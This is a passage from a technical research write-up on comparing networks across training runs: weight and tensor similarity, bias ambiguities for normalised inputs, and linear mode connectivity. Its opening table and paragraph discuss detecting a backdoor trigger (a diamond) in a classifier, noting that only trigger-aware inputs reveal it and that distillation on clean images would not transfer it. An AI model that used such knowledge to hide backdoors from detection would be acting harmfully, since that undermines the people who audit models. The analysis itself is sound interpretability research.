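| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weights compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
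| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |

The outputs on images with the diamond separate the groups best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. Training a copy on the classifier's outputs for clean images would do little to make it learn the units that detect the diamond.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues study the effect of such limited inputs on ordinary networks in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). They use "neuron identifiability" differently, to mean that separate training runs assign the same feature to the same numbered neuron. Fixing some of each neuron's weights at random values can encourage this, because reordering the neurons is then no longer an exact symmetry. But on data from a subspace, neurons with different fixed weights can often still compute the same functions. For example, a neuron that gets no input from one pixel may be able to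 reconstruct its value from correlated pixels. Networks without any exact symmetry can therefore have large families of nearly equivalent solutions.

Two neurons are easier to swap when their fixed weights act similarly on the data. If the data vary in few directions and there are many neurons, some neurons must have fixed weights that act almost identically. Likewise, in a bilinear layer with many units and only two outputs, some of the units' output vectors must be nearly parallel.

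Bürgin and colleagues predict which solution training tends to reach from the smallest weight norm that a neuron needs to compute a given function on the data. Favoring a small norm also resolves part of the ambiguity in a bilinear layer. The component of w_a orthogonal to the data doesn't affect the loss, so weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Two runs with weight decay should therefore both lack this component, although the data don't determine it.

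### Inputs of fixed length

Transformers usually normalise the input to each layer, for example by scaling it to a fixed length R. If the layer has no biases, scaling its input x by c multiplies every output by c², so the values on the sphere |x| = R determine the function everywhere.

With an output bias, the layer's outputs on the sphere of radius R no longer determine its tensor slices. On that sphere, xᵀx equals R², so the constant s is the same function as (s/R²)xᵀx. We can therefore add s/R² times the identity matrix to an output's slice and subtract s from its bias without changing any output on the sphere. We can choose s separately for each output, which leaves one free number per output.

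There is no further ambiguity. Suppose a quadratic form plus a linear term plus a constant c is zero on the whole sphere of radius R. Replacing x with −x changes only the sign of the linear term, so this term must be zero. The quadratic form then equals −c on the sphere, so it must be −(c/R²)xᵀx. Biases inside the hidden units also produce constants, so they create the same ambiguity.

In a small layer, the trade can change the hidden units. With two inputs and R = 1,

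(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁² − 1 = 1 − 2x₂²

A unit that depends only on x₁, or only on x₂, can therefore replace a single unit that compares both inputs, if the bias compensates for the change.

When 2r < n, two layers with r product units each cannot differ by a nonzero multiple of xᵀx in any output. Their difference in an output is a sum of 2r products. Each real product is a difference of two squares, so its matrix has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and the matrix of the sum has at most 2r of each. But the matrix of a nonzero multiple of xᵀx has n eigenvalues of the same sign. This argument doesn't apply to wider layers, although the m extra free numbers are few compared with the entries of the function tensor.

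Adding a multiple of the identity to Q shifts all its eigenvalues by the same amount and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. But the shift can change which eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and it can turn a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one. So whether an output looks low-rank can depend on how much of a constant is in the layer's bias and how much is in its weights. Pearce and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by training without biases.

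Unnormalised inputs may not help much. For a standard Gaussian vector with 768 entries, the standard deviation of xᵀx is about 5% of its mean, so a multiple of xᵀx is still hard to tell from a constant.

### Averaging the weights of two runs

Another way to compare two training runs is to measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. If the loss stays low, the runs are linearly mode-connected. Researchers often first reorder the hidden units of one network to match those of the other as closely as possible.

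Interpolating between two layers' weights can reveal differences that comparing their functions would miss. In the rotation example, the average of a and a′ and the average of b and b′ both have length cos 22.5° ≈ 0.92. A layer with these averaged vectors gives only 85% of the first output, even though the two original layers agree on that output exactly. Reordering the units or flipping their signs doesn't help, because every such pairing leaves an angle of at least 45 degrees between paired vectors.

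Bürgin and colleagues bound the loss at any point on the line. Their bound uses the deviation between the network's outputs at that point and the corresponding weighted average of the outputs at the two ends. If the loss is convex and changes at most L times as fast as the outputs, it exceeds the weighted average of the two end losses by at most L times the root mean square of this deviation. The deviation is small when the units are well matched, but also when the mismatched units contribute little to the output. Loss is also a better measure than accuracy, because a classifier whose scores all shrink to 85% of their original size still gives the same answers.

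They also show how to make separate runs agree without reordering, by making the fixed random weights much larger than the trained ones. But such a network stays close to one with random features and can't learn certain functions well.
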